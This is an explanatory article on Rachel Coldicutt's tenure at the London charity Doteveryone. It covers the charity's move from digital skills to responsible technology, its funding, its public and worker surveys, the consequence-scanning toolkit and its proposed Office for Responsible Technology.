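# Rachel Coldicutt at Doteveryone: responsible technology, 2016–2019

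## From digital skills to responsible technology

Rachel Coldicutt is a British researcher and strategist who works on the social effects of new technology. From November 2016 to late 2019 she was chief executive of Doteveryone, a small London charity and think tank founded by Martha Lane Fox. Under Coldicutt the charity stopped teaching basic digital skills, such as searching the web or applying for a job online. It began working on what it called responsible technology, meaning technology whose makers consider its effects on people and society and are accountable for them.

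The idea for Doteveryone came from the BBC's Richard Dimbleby Lecture in March 2015. The speaker, Martha Lane Fox, a co-founder of the travel site Lastminute.com and a crossbench member of the House of Lords, asked for a new national institution for the internet age. In *Dot Everyone*, the excerpt that the Science Museum published, she argued that big commercial platforms were shaping too much of digital life and that the civic side needed more influence. The institution would have three jobs: to educate everyone about the internet, from legislators to the 10 million adults without basic digital skills; to put women at the heart of the technology sector; and to work on ethical questions, such as whether children need rights online and what counts as an acceptable use of drones. She also started a petition to the prime minister, as UKTN reported in *Martha Lane Fox launches Change.org petition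 for a digital public space* (2015), and more than 10,600 people signed it.

Lane Fox had wanted an independent body with a strong mandate from government, but she got an existing charity funded by grants and corporate donations. She already chaired Go ON UK, a digital skills partnership whose founders included Age UK, the BBC, Lloyds Banking Group and the Post Office. It had taken over from her earlier campaign, Race Online 2012, in April 2012, according to the Government Digital Service's *Race Online 2012 hands the baton to Go ON UK* (2012). Go ON UK merged with Doteveryone in April 2016, according to Age UK London's *Past Projects* (2015, since updated).

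Doteveryone legally continued Go ON UK's existing charity and company. The Charity Commission's *Governance DOTEVERYONE* lists a single charity, number 1146972, which registered in April 2012 and was previously named Go ON UK. Companies House's *Company Overview for DOTEVERYONE (06960661)* shows that the company kept the name Go ON UK Limited until 24 October 2017. A separate company called Doteveryone, set up in December 2015, was classified as "non-trading" and dissolved in May 2017, according to Companies House's overview of company 09899322. For most of her first year, Coldicutt was therefore still legally running the skills charity while closing its skills work.

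### Coldicutt's appointment

Coldicutt came from digital media and the arts. She had worked on new technology for almost twenty years at the BBC, Microsoft, BT, Channel 4 and elsewhere, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Rachel Coldicutt OBE*, and had been head of digital media at the Royal Opera House. She also founded Culture Hack Day, an event for technologists and arts organisations, and co-founded the arts innovation agency Caper, according to her HuffPost biography.

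In *A new CEO for Doteveryone*, dated 6 October 2016, Lane Fox announced that Coldicutt, already the organisation's director of products and services, would become chief executive on 1 November. She succeeded Russell Davies, the interim chief executive, whom Lane Fox credited with narrowing the organisation's objectives to a few core projects.

Coldicutt was Doteveryone's second chief executive, after Davies, who held the post only on an interim basis. She led the organisation through nearly all of its work on responsible technology. The Oxford Internet Institute and Creative PEC, in *Rachel Coldicutt*, both give her title as "founding CEO", and some accounts date the job from 2015. But in *Doteveryone is hiring a new CEO* (2019), she thanked Davies as "our first CEO". In the same post she wrote of leaving "after four years" and of "setting up Doteveryone", which may be where the 2015 date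 and the "founding" come from. She had evidently joined early and counted her time from then.

Lane Fox planned for Coldicutt to work alongside a managing director, combining "the strategic and creative with the 'commercial'". Coldicutt's *Growing the team* (2016) lists the managing director's duties as partnerships, fundraising, operations, and commercial activity through a community interest company. Louise Marston joined from the innovation foundation Nesta to fill the post. The Resolution Foundation's *Louise Marston* confirms that she held it, but the only dates, February 2017 to November 2019, come from Stackforce's *Louise Marston*, a third-party careers page. If they are right, she arrived three months after Coldicutt took over and left at about the same time as Coldicutt. On that page, Marston says she was responsible for finance, legal matters, governance, fundraising and staffing,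 and shared responsibility for the organisation's vision and reputation with Coldicutt. Some of the work described below is therefore as much Marston's as Coldicutt's.

### Giving up the skills work

In late October 2016, just before Coldicutt took over, Doteveryone was training residents of Croydon and Lewisham in basic digital skills, mentoring MPs and studying how the NHS could improve end-of-life care for older people. On 14 February 2017 it announced in *We're handing our Basic Digital Skills work to the Tech Partnership* that the partnership, a network of employers, would lead the digital skills programme from 31 March.

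The programme had achieved a fair amount in five years under two names. The charity had defined the UK's basic digital skills framework, set up an annual survey to measure those skills, and built a heatmap of where people were most likely to be digitally excluded. In a year of work in the two boroughs, it had helped to train more than 6,300 people. Some of the teaching was one-to-one. Age UK London described sessions with volunteers in Thornton Heath, held twice a week for 30 weeks.

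Doteveryone said it was leaving digital skills work because people now widely recognised the need for it. It did not say the need had gone, and in the same announcement it put the number of adults without basic digital skills at more than 12 million. Its 6,300 trainees amounted to roughly one for every 1,900 of those adults. The framework and the survey, which others could keep using, were probably the larger legacy. The government's *Taking forward the UK Digital Strategy on digital skills and inclusion* (2017) reported that the share of people who had never been online had fallen from 17% in 2011 to 10% in 2016, and that another 1.1 million people had gained basic digital skills in the past year.

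Two weeks after the handover announcement, the government launched its digital strategy, which covered skills, business practices, connectivity and innovation. In her reply, *A digital strategy for everyone?*, which Doteveryone published on 1 March 2017, Coldicutt argued for a different focus. She wrote that most people in Britain already lived with technology every day, so they should not only be able to use it but also understand its impact on their lives and know how to protect their privacy, safety and rights. Doteveryone called this digital understanding. Someone who is quite good at using a social network may still lack it if, for example, they have no idea how the network makes money.

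She asked for the strategy to include "clear ethical policies" alongside infrastructure and security, and named two priorities for the year: better digital leadership in government and business, and research into British attitudes to technology. The charity's register entry, the Charity Commission's *DOTEVERYONE*, similarly states that the digital society "should be just as important as the digital economy".

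This was only partly a break with the founding idea, since the 2015 lecture had included both education and ethics. But the petition had asked supporters to "make Britain brilliant at the internet", and when Lane Fox wrote to them again in *3 years on and lots has happened* (2018), she presented championing responsible technology as part of the original ambition. Her summary of the current work did not include the lecture's second aim, women in the sector.

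### Three attempts at a definition

The new purpose needed a definition, and Doteveryone went through several. The first came in May 2017, without a named author, though readers were to contact "Laura", presumably Laura James, the technology principal. Doteveryone's *Exploring what "responsible technology" means* set out ten draft areas:

1. Business models, ownership and control: a structure that suits the technology, a reasonable split of the value, and taxes paid.
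2. Employment and working conditions: fair pay and inclusive workplaces, down through the supply chain.
3. Reward for contributions: a fair return to people whose labour or information a service uses.
4. Societal impact: adding something to the world, or at least taking nothing away.
5. Unintended consequences: plans for possible harms, and for what happens if a product succeeds overwhelmingly.
6. Maintenance, service and support: updates for a reasonable period, and a plan for customers if the business fails or changes hands.
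7. Understandability: terms, costs and data handling that people can follow, and a clear way to complain.
8. Best practice: suitable standards, products that work with other products, and human-centred design.
9. Usability: a service that works for someone with memory problems, a carer or an old phone.
10. Context and environment: attention to everyone who may encounter the product, such as a child or a guest in a house full of connected devices.

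About half of these would apply to any company. Doteveryone also deliberately left out algorithmic bias, advertising-funded monopolies and self-driving cars, hoping general headings would outlast particular controversies. The result was broad, and a small firm would have struggled to act on all of it.

Coldicutt published her own version in November 2017 in *The tech industry needs a moral compass*, a Doteveryone post mainly about why the industry should change its values. She offered five draft principles, which she called "far from perfect". In her draft, responsible technology does not knowingly deepen vulnerabilities and inequalities or create new ones; it protects existing democratic and human rights; its makers are mindful of their ethical, social and human impact; it has controls to guard against unintended consequences and react to them; and it is designed with security and safety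 in mind.

The five principles added human rights and democracy, which were not among the ten areas, and left out pay, tax, supply chains, rewards for contributors, long-term support and accessibility. Coldicutt wanted values "specific enough to test against", and some of the five meet that standard better than others. An auditor could check whether a product has controls in place, but would find it much harder to check whether a team is mindful. Because of the word "knowingly", a company that never looked for the inequality it was making worse would not breach the principle on inequality, though it might breach the one on unintended consequences.

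Meanwhile, Doteveryone tested the ten areas in a pilot called Trustworthy Tech Partners, in which a group of technology organisations worked through exercises to document what they did in each area. The pilot led to the three Cs, which Doteveryone set out in April 2018 in *Introducing the three Cs of Responsible Technology*. Context meant looking past the individual user to effects on communities and institutions. Contribution meant showing clearly who puts value into a product and what they get in exchange. Continuity meant keeping a product safe, reliable, accessible and supported in what the charity called "real, messy human lives".

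When Doteveryone narrowed the model from ten to three, it openly assumed that the business around the product was already responsible in its employment, governance and sustainability. It reasoned that other schemes covered those things, among them B Corps, a certification for companies that meet social and environmental standards. This assumption made the model usable by a product team, which has no say over its employer's tax affairs, but it also meant that a firm with bad labour practices could do well on all three.

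By July, Doteveryone had replaced continuity with consequences as one of the Cs. *A model to help tech companies make responsible technology a reality* explained that the new set was better able to address "the most urgent issues". This was a few months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of Facebook data in political campaigns, when unforeseen harm was a widespread concern. Unintended consequences, previously the fifth of the ten areas, now had their own pillar. Security, support and reliability were reduced to a single item among five possible causes of trouble, and the description no longer mentioned accessibility.

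Doteveryone's standard for contribution also changed, from fair reward to informed consent. In 2017 it held that services should reward people fairly for their labour and information. Its example was Google's reCAPTCHA, the "I'm not a robot" test whose answers help to train Google's systems. In July 2018 it used the same example but wrote that such unpaid work "isn't inherently a bad thing", provided that people know about it, understand what they are contributing to and have a choice.

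A hypothetical start-up building a fitness monitor illustrates the final model. Doteveryone had mentioned such a monitor in April as a product that is at once a wearable, a connected device and a phone app, and may also use machine learning.

Under context, the team considers the wearer in four roles. As an individual, she wants to sleep better. As a consumer, she has bought a device and wants it to keep working. As a worker, she may have received it from her employer, who would like to see her step counts. As a member of society, she has a stake in whether insurers start using such data to set prices. The roles conflict, since a sharing feature that motivates her in her own time can expose her at work. Doteveryone told teams to expect such conflicts and be comfortable with them.

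Consequences come next, with a list of five causes to prompt the discussion:

- Displacement: a clinic might replace a nurse's check-up with a data feed.
- Unintended uses: a controlling partner could follow the wearer's location.
- Changes in social norms: friends who compare scores may come to treat a day's rest as failure.
- Weak security, support and reliability: an attacker steals health records, or the alerts stop when the updates do.
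- Understanding blindspots: customers find out late that the company sells their readings.

The team is also meant to look for good surprises, such as a monitor that picks up an irregular heartbeat nobody was checking for. It then takes steps to limit the harms, perhaps by leaving location sharing off until the wearer turns it on, and talks to the people affected. Under contribution, the team would recognise that every wearer's pulse data improves the product for later buyers, and that wearers label data for free whenever they correct the app, for example by changing a run to a walk. It would tell wearers this and let them refuse. It would also share what it had learned about safety with other firms.

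The three Cs don't settle whether the monitor should go on sale. Doteveryone called the model a framework, not an "ethical bible", and said that a company didn't take on sole liability for the consequences by working through them. A start-up could complete every step in good faith and still sell the readings to insurers, with a clear notice and a box to tick. In 2017 it would also have had to ask what the factory paid the people who assembled the monitor. The charity later drew on the model for TechTransformed, its set of tools for product teams.

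### Who paid

Companies whose conduct was in question supplied part of Doteveryone's funding. In November 2017 Doteveryone announced a partnership with Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Omidyar Network joined Google, BT and the BBC as a "primary partner". Its money was to pay for work on standards, a possible trust mark, an independent body to help citizens, and a public campaign. By early 2019, when Omidyar Network extended its support, Doteveryone named its core funders as Omidyar, BT and the software company Sage.

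Doteveryone's *2018/19 Annual Review* (2019) lists the amounts. Omidyar gave £374,156, and BT and Sage gave £200,000 each. Together these made up two-thirds of Doteveryone's income of £1,154,099. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, gave £92,130 for research on social care. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, whose internet policy Doteveryone was trying to shape, paid a little over £103,000 under two headings. The BBC no longer appears in the list.

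Income had fallen sharply when the skills work ended. The handover came at the end of a financial year, and the Charity Commission's *Financial history DOTEVERYONE* shows income of £1.95 million for the year to March 2017 and £918,300 for the next. Spending fell more slowly, and the charity ran a deficit of £232,237 in 2017/18, the first year of the new direction, before a surplus of £46,570 in 2018/19. In the year to March 2020, when Coldicutt left, income fell again, to £737,800, against spending of £1.09 million. The annual review names a team of 16 in late 2019, including Coldicutt, Marston and an intern.

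In 2017 Doteveryone promised that its primary partners' money would not influence "the framing or the outcomes of our work". It went further in its closing acknowledgements, writing that funders had had no influence over its "priorities or policy positions".

The claim about policy positions is plausible, since the charity spent 2018 calling for stronger oversight of the industry that was helping fund it. The claim about priorities is harder to accept, because nearly two-fifths of the charity's 2018/19 income was restricted, meaning it could spend the money only on the purpose agreed with the donor, and a small organisation does more of the work it has money for.

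Doteveryone also had personal ties to Google. Sarah Hunter, one of the trustees it introduced in October 2019, was director of global public policy at X, formerly Google X, and had earlier run Google's UK public policy team. Doteveryone softened its line on reCAPTCHA after listing Google as a primary partner, but neither post connects the two, and the July text still names Google as the company that benefits. The pilot with technology firms is at least as likely an explanation, since it had already pushed the whole model towards things a product team could do.

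## Surveys, design tools and a proposed regulator

Coldicutt had made research into British attitudes a priority for 2017, and this research became a series of surveys called *People, Power and Technology*. Doteveryone used the results to argue that companies should design products differently and government should regulate them better.

### What the public knew

The polling firm BritainThinks carried out the first survey in December 2017, questioning 2,038 people online and, by phone, 500 people who used the internet at most once a week. It had also held focus groups that July with 32 people from Watford and Leeds. The BBC paid for the work. Catherine Miller, Coldicutt and Abbey Kos wrote the first of two reports, Doteveryone's *People, Power and Technology* (2018), on attitudes.

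Its headline finding was that half of the respondents (50%) saw a big improvement in the lives of people like themselves because of the internet, while just 12% rated its effect on society as very positive. These figures count only the most enthusiastic answers. When milder positive answers are included, 82% thought the internet had made their own lives better and 56% thought it had been good for society, which narrows the gap from 38 points to 26. 20% thought it had been bad for society. Nearly half (47%) felt they had no choice but to sign up to services despite their concerns. Asked who should enforce rules on fair treatment, 66% chose government, 61% the companies and 60% an independent body.

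The second report, Doteveryone's *People Power and Technology* (2018), covered digital understanding and listed five "blindspots":

- 83% did not know that companies can collect information about them that other people have shared.
- 62% did not realise that their social networks can affect the news they see.
- 47% had not noticed prices changing when they searched repeatedly, or friends and family seeing different prices.
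- 45% did not know that the information they enter on websites and social media can help to target adverts.
- 24% did not know how technology companies make money.

In the body of the report, the 62% are people who didn't know that the news they see online can depend on who they are connected to on social media. Someone could be unaware of that and still know that Facebook chooses what to show them. BritainThinks put the detailed questions on understanding only to the online group, so the figure covers only internet users and leaves out the people most likely to be unsure.

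A self-report survey is good evidence of what people believe and feel, and there was little such evidence in 2018. It is weaker evidence of what they understand, since people can tick a correct statement by guessing or miss one because of its wording. The finding on prices has a different problem, because a shopper who has never noticed a price change may never have been shown one, which the survey could not check. A survey also cannot show whether people who understand more are better protected. Coldicutt later had doubts about measuring digital understanding.

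Doteveryone repeated the survey in 2020, after Coldicutt had left. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller, Kitcher and colleagues, 2020) reports on BritainThinks' online survey of more than 2,000 UK adults just before the first Covid lockdown, and on focus groups with 30 people just after it began.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The internet has made life a lot better for people like me | 50% | 38% |
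| It has made life a lot or a little better | 82% | 81% |
| It has been good for society | 56% | 58% |
| I have no choice but to sign up, despite concerns | 47% | 47% |
| There is no point reading terms and conditions | 43% | 45% |
| Companies collect information others share about me | 17% | 57% |
| Companies use my data to target adverts | 70% | 79% |
| Companies sell my data to others | 56% | 72% |

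The fall in enthusiasm is probably real. The 2020 survey had no phone group, so it left out people who barely use the internet, which should, if anything, have raised the figure. The apparent gains in understanding are less certain. Miller and colleagues called the rise in awareness of how companies use data "a significant increase", but warned in a footnote that the questions had a different structure and "cannot be directly compared". The jump from 17% to 57% in little over two years looks at least partly due to the wording. They published no new figure for the 62%. The closest result is that 41% thought most search engines would show them the same results as everyone else.

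Even if understanding improved, people did not feel more in control. The two answers about terms and conditions hardly changed, and 26% of the public said they had reported a problem online and nothing had happened. This weakened the case for relying on public education alone, and Miller and colleagues put more emphasis on product design, regulation and complaints.

### Technology workers

Between Doteveryone's two public surveys, Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 UK technology workers online for Doteveryone in February and March 2019. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019), which Miller wrote and Coldicutt edited, published the results that May. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, Innovate UK and Omidyar Network funded the work.

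The workers liked technology more than the public did, and 81% thought it had benefited society, but 45% said the sector had too little regulation. Government regulation was the workers' most common choice for making companies consider the consequences of their products. Only 2% thought a voluntary pledge, like a doctor's Hippocratic oath, would work best.

The figure that travelled furthest was the 18% who had left a job. Packt, a technology publisher, reported that 18% of respondents had quit over ethical concerns. That is wrong. In the survey, 28% of workers had seen a decision about a technology that they felt could harm people or society, and the 18% is a share of those workers:

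- 1,010 people answered the survey.
- 287 of them (28%) had seen such a decision.
- 53 of those 287 (18%) had left their company as a result.
- 53 out of 1,010 is 5%.

If 18% of all respondents had quit, that would have been about 182 people, more than three times the real number. The actual share, 5%, is still notable for a workforce. Doteveryone did not cause the mistake. Miller and Coldicutt gave both figures, and Doteveryone's announcement, *Tech workers call time on moving fast and breaking things*, says "of those". But the announcement leaves out the 5%, which made the 18% easy to misread.

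The figures were much higher for people working on AI. Of the AI workers surveyed, 59% had seen a potentially harmful decision, and 27% of that group had left, or 16% of all AI workers in the survey. Packt again made the mistake of giving 27% as the share of all AI workers who had quit. Miller and Coldicutt do not say how many AI workers took part. Only 53 people in the whole sample had left a job for this reason, so the 16% must represent fewer people than that, perhaps a couple of dozen. Concern was probably more common in AI, but the exact rate of departures is very uncertain.

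Doteveryone presented all this to employers as a problem of staff retention, citing a 2014 estimate that each departure costs a company £30,000. But its own data suggested at least as strongly that speaking up worked for most people who did it. Only 10% of those who saw a harmful decision did nothing, while about half raised it with colleagues and 47% with a manager or HR. Of those who reported a concern, 79% said it was resolved satisfactorily, as did 93% of the AI workers among them.

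More recent research is less encouraging on that point. For *A New Digital Divide* (2025), Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024. About 80% agreed that developers face ethical issues in their work, and more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. When asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used for surveillance, 74% said they would still build it and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the matter.

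The two surveys measure different things. Doteveryone asked British workers what they had done about a decision they already thought harmful, while Miklian and Hoelscher, who describe their sample as exploratory, asked Californians about a hypothetical order. An employee can also complain to a manager and then build the feature anyway. Still, both surveys found plenty of unease, and neither suggests that many developers will stop a product by refusing to work on it.

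### Consequence scanning

The workers' survey also gave Doteveryone an argument for TechTransformed, a set of tools it released the same year. Miller and Coldicutt found that 78% of workers would like practical methods, workshops and resources for building technology with its consequences in mind. But it is easy to agree to that in a survey, and the same workers ranked anticipating consequences as the lowest priority in their jobs. When they did consider consequences, they relied mostly on their own moral compass, internet searches and conversations with colleagues.

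Consequence scanning was meant to make those conversations a routine part of product development. Sam Brown of Doteveryone, who also co-led the research for the workers' survey, wrote the manual. In a session, people who know the product's code, business and users answer three questions: what the intended and unintended consequences of a feature are, which good ones they want to encourage, and which bad ones they want to reduce.

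Take a hypothetical video service that wants to start the next episode automatically. The session might go like this:

1. The product manager explains the feature and the reason for it, which is that people will watch more and fewer will cancel.
2. Everyone writes down consequences, intended or not, and reads them out. Someone who finds a remote control hard to use can keep watching without help. Children stay up late. A viewer on a limited phone plan runs out of data. Programmes play to people who have fallen asleep, which wastes electricity, and the waste grows if every other service copies the idea.
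3. The team sorts the list by how much control it has. It can act on children's bedtimes and data use itself. It can only influence the company's target for hours watched, which the directors set. It can monitor whether competitors follow.
4. The team decides what to do and gives each job to a named person. One developer turns the feature off by default on children's profiles, another adds a prompt asking whether anyone is still watching, and the product manager takes the problem of the target to the directors.
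5. The team keeps the list and returns to it when the feature changes or the first viewing figures come in.

The method is weakest at the third step. If the company judges the team by hours watched, the prompt may well disappear after a disappointing quarter. In the 2019 survey, workers' most commonly perceived obstacle to considering consequences was their company's focus on revenue and growth. A workshop can reveal that conflict, but a product team usually can't resolve it.

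Coldicutt described the thinking behind the toolkit to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2021 (*Digital regulation*, 2021). She said teams often have to build features that bring people back more often or keep them longer, and nobody asks them about the environmental impact or what would happen if everyone used the feature. She thought this kind of foresight was not very hard and did not take "a huge amount of time".

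There is little evidence that consequence scanning changed products. Miller and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the TechTransformed methods "have helped tech companies change how they design and build products", but they named no company and described no product that turned out differently. Testing the claim would require comparing products that teams released after a session with those that similar teams released without one. Consequence scanning is a sensible way to run a meeting, but its effect on products will remain unknown until someone makes that comparison.

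### The Office for Responsible Technology

Doteveryone did not expect companies to reform through workshops alone. In May 2018 its green paper, *Regulating for Responsible Technology* (Ohrvik-Stott and Miller, 2018), called for an independent internet regulator. The paper argued that existing regulators reacted too late, looked at outcomes but not at how companies designed their products, and neglected wider social harms by concentrating on individual rights. It also found gaps between regulators. For instance, targeted advertising concerned both the Advertising Standards Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, but neither was looking at it directly.

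Expertise was another problem. Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower, told MPs that the ICO had asked him questions a database engineer would not have needed to ask.

By October Doteveryone had dropped the idea of a single regulator. Miller, Jacob Ohrvik-Stott and Coldicutt wrote the final report. Doteveryone's launch post, *Introducing the Office for Responsible Technology*, called it "a significant departure" from the original plan. After 48 interviews, the team had concluded that one regulator for the whole internet couldn't work, because digital technology was now part of every regulator's job. When an algorithm decides who gets a mortgage, for example, that is still a lending decision, and a financial regulator knows more about lending than an internet regulator would.

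The new body would therefore support the existing regulators. It had three functions:

- Empowering regulators: finding the gaps between their remits, recommending new powers, building up their technical skills and warning them of what was coming.
- Informing the public and policymakers: commissioning research on the benefits and harms of technology, publishing plain guidance, and consulting people on the values behind regulation.
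- Supporting redress: setting standards for how companies handle complaints, auditing them, and mediating when a company and a complainant could not agree.

Doteveryone put the cost at about £37 million a year and said the benefits would repay this "a hundred times over". That would be £3.7 billion a year, and the post gives no calculation to support it.

The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, raised the most detailed objections, mostly about redress. But in its wiki entry on the report, *Regulating for Responsible Technology*, the group thought that a body to develop policy and help regulators had "a great deal of merit".

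One concern was the breadth of the Office's role. Doteveryone had given the example of a borrower who suspects that she pays more interest than her neighbours because of her race, and whose mortgage broker does not resolve her complaint. The Office would look at how the broker had handled the complaint and audit the algorithm. But financial and data protection law already govern whether the broker behaved lawfully, and Open Rights Group doubted that a general technology body could intervene effectively.

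Mediation raised a different problem, because a dispute can involve three parties. The report had mentioned the consumer campaigner Martin Lewis, who took Facebook to court over fake adverts that used his image, but the advertiser in such a case may have its own version of events. Open Rights Group pointed out that a platform that becomes liable once someone complains has a strong incentive to remove the material. It also worried that if a public body made platforms enforce their own rules more strictly, the state would be helping to remove legal speech, and governments could then press platforms to tighten those rules.

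These are good objections to the third function, especially for social media, but they mostly don't apply to the first two. Doteveryone had partly anticipated the problem of breadth by allowing sector ombudsmen to take over complaints. It had less of an answer on speech. According to Open Rights Group, the report did not discuss whether a state regulator should do this at all.

### What Parliament and government did

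In March 2019 the House of Lords Communications Committee recommended a different body, a Digital Authority, in *Regulating in a digital world*. The Authority would have co-ordinated regulators, had the power to instruct them to deal with specific problems, and reported to the Cabinet Office and to Parliament. The committee had certainly read Doteveryone's work, because it described Doteveryone's proposal two paragraphs before making its own and elsewhere quoted Coldicutt's warning that social media was only "the tip of the iceberg". But Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, had also suggested a body to scan for new trends and help co-ordinate regulators, and the committee did not say where its own idea came from.

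The government did not create the Authority. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Government responds to House of Lords Communications Committee's report*, ministers said the recommendations were "closely aligned" with their existing approach, the Digital Charter. Baroness Harding, until recently a Doteveryone trustee, disagreed in the Lords that June. In Parallel Parliament's *Regulating in a Digital World (Communications Committee Report) Debate* (2019), she said the charter looked more like a work plan, and that the ministry responsible had to be both "poacher and gamekeeper", attracting technology investment while protecting people from the industry.

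The government focused instead on harmful content. In 2019 it proposed a legal duty of care for online services. After several years of revision, the proposal became the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces. The green paper had discussed a duty of care, but Ohrvik-Stott and Miller credited the idea to William Perrin, a former civil servant, so the government's adoption of it is not evidence of Doteveryone's influence. Regulators' capacity also remained a problem. Neudert (2023), in *Regulatory capacity capture*, found that the government's lack of resources compared with the platforms had significantly affected how the Act developed.

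In 2020 the regulators set up their own co-ordinating body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. It describes itself as a voluntary forum of four bodies: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the ICO and Ofcom. It does some of what Doteveryone wanted from the first function, such as sharing knowledge and looking ahead, but it has no powers over its members. A Lords committee called it "a small step", according to UK Parliament's *Digital regulation still not joined-up and effective enough* (2021). In March 2022 the government agreed that the regulators needed to work together more closely, according to WiredGov's *Government responds to Committee's report on digital regulation* (2022).

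Coldicutt gave evidence in 2021, when she was a non-executive at Ofcom but speaking for herself. She called the forum "a very useful administrative body" but said that the public "still need a front door for redress". Lord Lipsey, one of the peers questioning her, replied with the example of an unsolicited email he had received selling a financial product. He couldn't decide whether to complain to the Financial Conduct Authority or to the Information Commissioner.

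The Online Safety Act provides only part of that route for complaints. Since 2025 platforms have had to tackle illegal content and protect children, and the Act requires them to run complaints procedures. Ofcom can fine companies that break the rules, but it does not settle disputes between a platform and an individual user. The Act also lets certain organisations bring "super-complaints" about widespread problems. Doteveryone recommended something similar in 2020, though British consumer law had allowed super-complaints since 2002.

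In January 2026 Lord Willetts, chair of the newer Regulatory Innovation Office, published a paper on how smarter regulation could bring new technologies to market and help the economy grow, according to King's College London's *Lord Willetts sets out vision for pro-innovation regulation to boost UK growth* (2026). Doteveryone also wanted its proposed Office for Responsible Technology to help regulators keep up with innovation, but it wanted the office to help people harmed by innovation as well.

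## Her arguments about technology ethics

Colleagues produced or contributed to much of the work on surveys, tools and regulation, but Coldicutt set out her own views in blog posts, newspaper articles and talks. In 2017 she wanted the technology industry to agree on a minimum ethical standard, but she had changed her mind by 2019, when she suspected companies of writing ethical codes to establish how little they could get away with.

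### Values, investors and staff

She set out the earlier position in the "moral compass" post that Doteveryone published in November 2017, the one with the five draft principles. Her reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Technology was already doing harm, for example through addictive platforms and interference in elections, so the industry could not wait years for research.
2. No automated test or simple rule would catch such harm before a product went out. People had to keep watching for it and using their judgement.
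3. Outside regulation was taking shape, but within the industry "the fastest levers for change are probably investment and talent".
4. Investors could turn down unethical companies, and skilled staff could challenge business cases.
5. To act together they needed shared values, based on "Do No Harm" and specific enough to test.

She wanted these values to become a minimum standard for every company. She imagined chief executives admitting they had been wrong, stopping the harmful practice and making some reparation, and shareholders respecting them for it. A union or professional body might follow.

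Her examples are less encouraging than she made them sound. Mitch and Freada Kapor, early investors in Uber, criticised the company's culture publicly only after they felt they had "hit a dead end" trying to influence it quietly. She also cited Roger McNamee as a case of investor pressure, but he had concluded that Google and Facebook, which he had invested in, both needed regulation. The Never Again pledge is a better example, because the American technology workers who signed it said in advance which databases they would refuse to build. But a refusal stops a project only if the company can't find someone else to do the work, and in Doteveryone's later survey only about one worker in twenty had left a job over a harmful decision.

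The web technologist Robin Berjon, in *Ethicswishing*, argues that such norms cannot last without enforcement. A company that adopts non-binding values keeps the power to drop them, which he calls "reserve control", and over time it will use that power to make more money. The House of Lords Communications Committee similarly found in 2019 that internet companies had too often marked "their own homework" and could fail to meet even the standards in their own codes. Staff and investors can punish a company for breaking its word, but mostly when engineers are scarce or the company needs money.

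Coldicutt did not intend norms to work alone. Two months before her post, Doteveryone's *How do you solve a problem like technology?* (2017) had described a system of legislation, regulators, ombudsmen, campaigners, consumers, workers and investors, in which one part could make up for weakness in another. This is a reasonable reply, though the values themselves still depend on something firmer than goodwill. Doteveryone wanted them to be "imperatives" and gave as a model the Geneva Conventions, which are treaties.

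During 2018 she put more emphasis on law. In *Now that the digital tech industry is growing up*, published in The Independent that February, Coldicutt (2018) wrote that regulation was "not the opposite of innovation" and called for an independent body to tell people where to get help. In *Sir Tim Berners-Lee Is Right*, written for HuffPost UK to mark the web's 29th birthday in March, she said regulation needed to be tough and that countries should not wait for an international agreement. By January 2019, when the Evening Standard interviewed her, Doteveryone was also proposing to train regulators, including those responsible for fair elections, in technology and ethics.

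Coldicutt gave the most detail in May 2018, in evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications (*The internet*, 2018). She told the peers that self-regulation could not solve the problem and that the platforms would need "big regulatory incentives" to change. But she didn't want to leave everything to the government, whose own views of the internet, she said, probably needed regulating too. She called harmful content "a bit of a distraction" from the business models that encourage people to produce it. She preferred to regulate design, with standards and audits to deal with "dark patterns", screens that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Baroness Quin, one of the peers, had just described pressing "yes" by mistake when a word game asked to share her contact list, and finding no way to go back.

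Others thought the danger was too much regulation. In *Safeguarding Progress*, a paper published by the free-market Adam Smith Institute, Lesh, Dumitriu and Salter argued for "permissionless innovation", which leaves entrepreneurs free to experiment with new technologies and business models. They put technology's contribution to the British economy at £170 billion a year.

Coldicutt's case against innovation "at any price" relied on public opinion. In a New Statesman article, *People are not prepared to see innovation at any price*, Coldicutt (2018) reported that 69% of people would find it unacceptable for an online retailer to offer poorer families free one-day delivery if local shops closed as a result. Poorer people were the least willing to accept this trade-off. It is easy to object in a survey that mentions shop closures alongside free delivery, but shoppers see no such warning at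 an online checkout. That is also her best argument for acting early. Each customer makes a sensible choice, nobody can tell which order forced the local shops to close, and the harm becomes obvious only after they have gone.

### Good for whom?

Coldicutt wrote Doteveryone's *Tech ethics, who are they good for?* (2018) on a Friday night in June, prompted by two publications that had appeared within a week. One was a slide about innovation and its unintended consequences, from the investor Mary Meeker's annual presentation on internet trends. The other was Google's new AI principles, which included a promise to be "socially beneficial".

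She started from the view that what is good for one person is often bad for another. When a biased system makes decisions about people, its owners profit while others are treated unfairly, so the gain does not cancel the loss. Google had undertaken to weigh benefits against foreseeable risks, considering a "broad range of social and economic factors", but had not said whose benefits and risks it would consider or which values it would use to decide. She concluded that such a statement was too imprecise to be a principle unless it specified who would be helped and who would be harmed.

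Her example was Google Duplex, an assistant that telephones businesses in a human-sounding voice to make bookings. It is good for people who hate making phone calls but less good for whoever answers, who in her view has a right to know that the caller is a robot. Asking "for whom?" is useful here because a team that thinks only about its customer may never consider the receptionist. An announcement at the start of the call would deal with much of the problem, with little inconvenience to the customer.

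No company can list the winners and losers of every future product in a short statement of principles, as Google could have replied, and courts work with vague words such as "reasonable" every day. But courts give reasons in public, and the losing side can often appeal. When a company interprets its own principles in private, the receptionist gets no public explanation and has no way to appeal.

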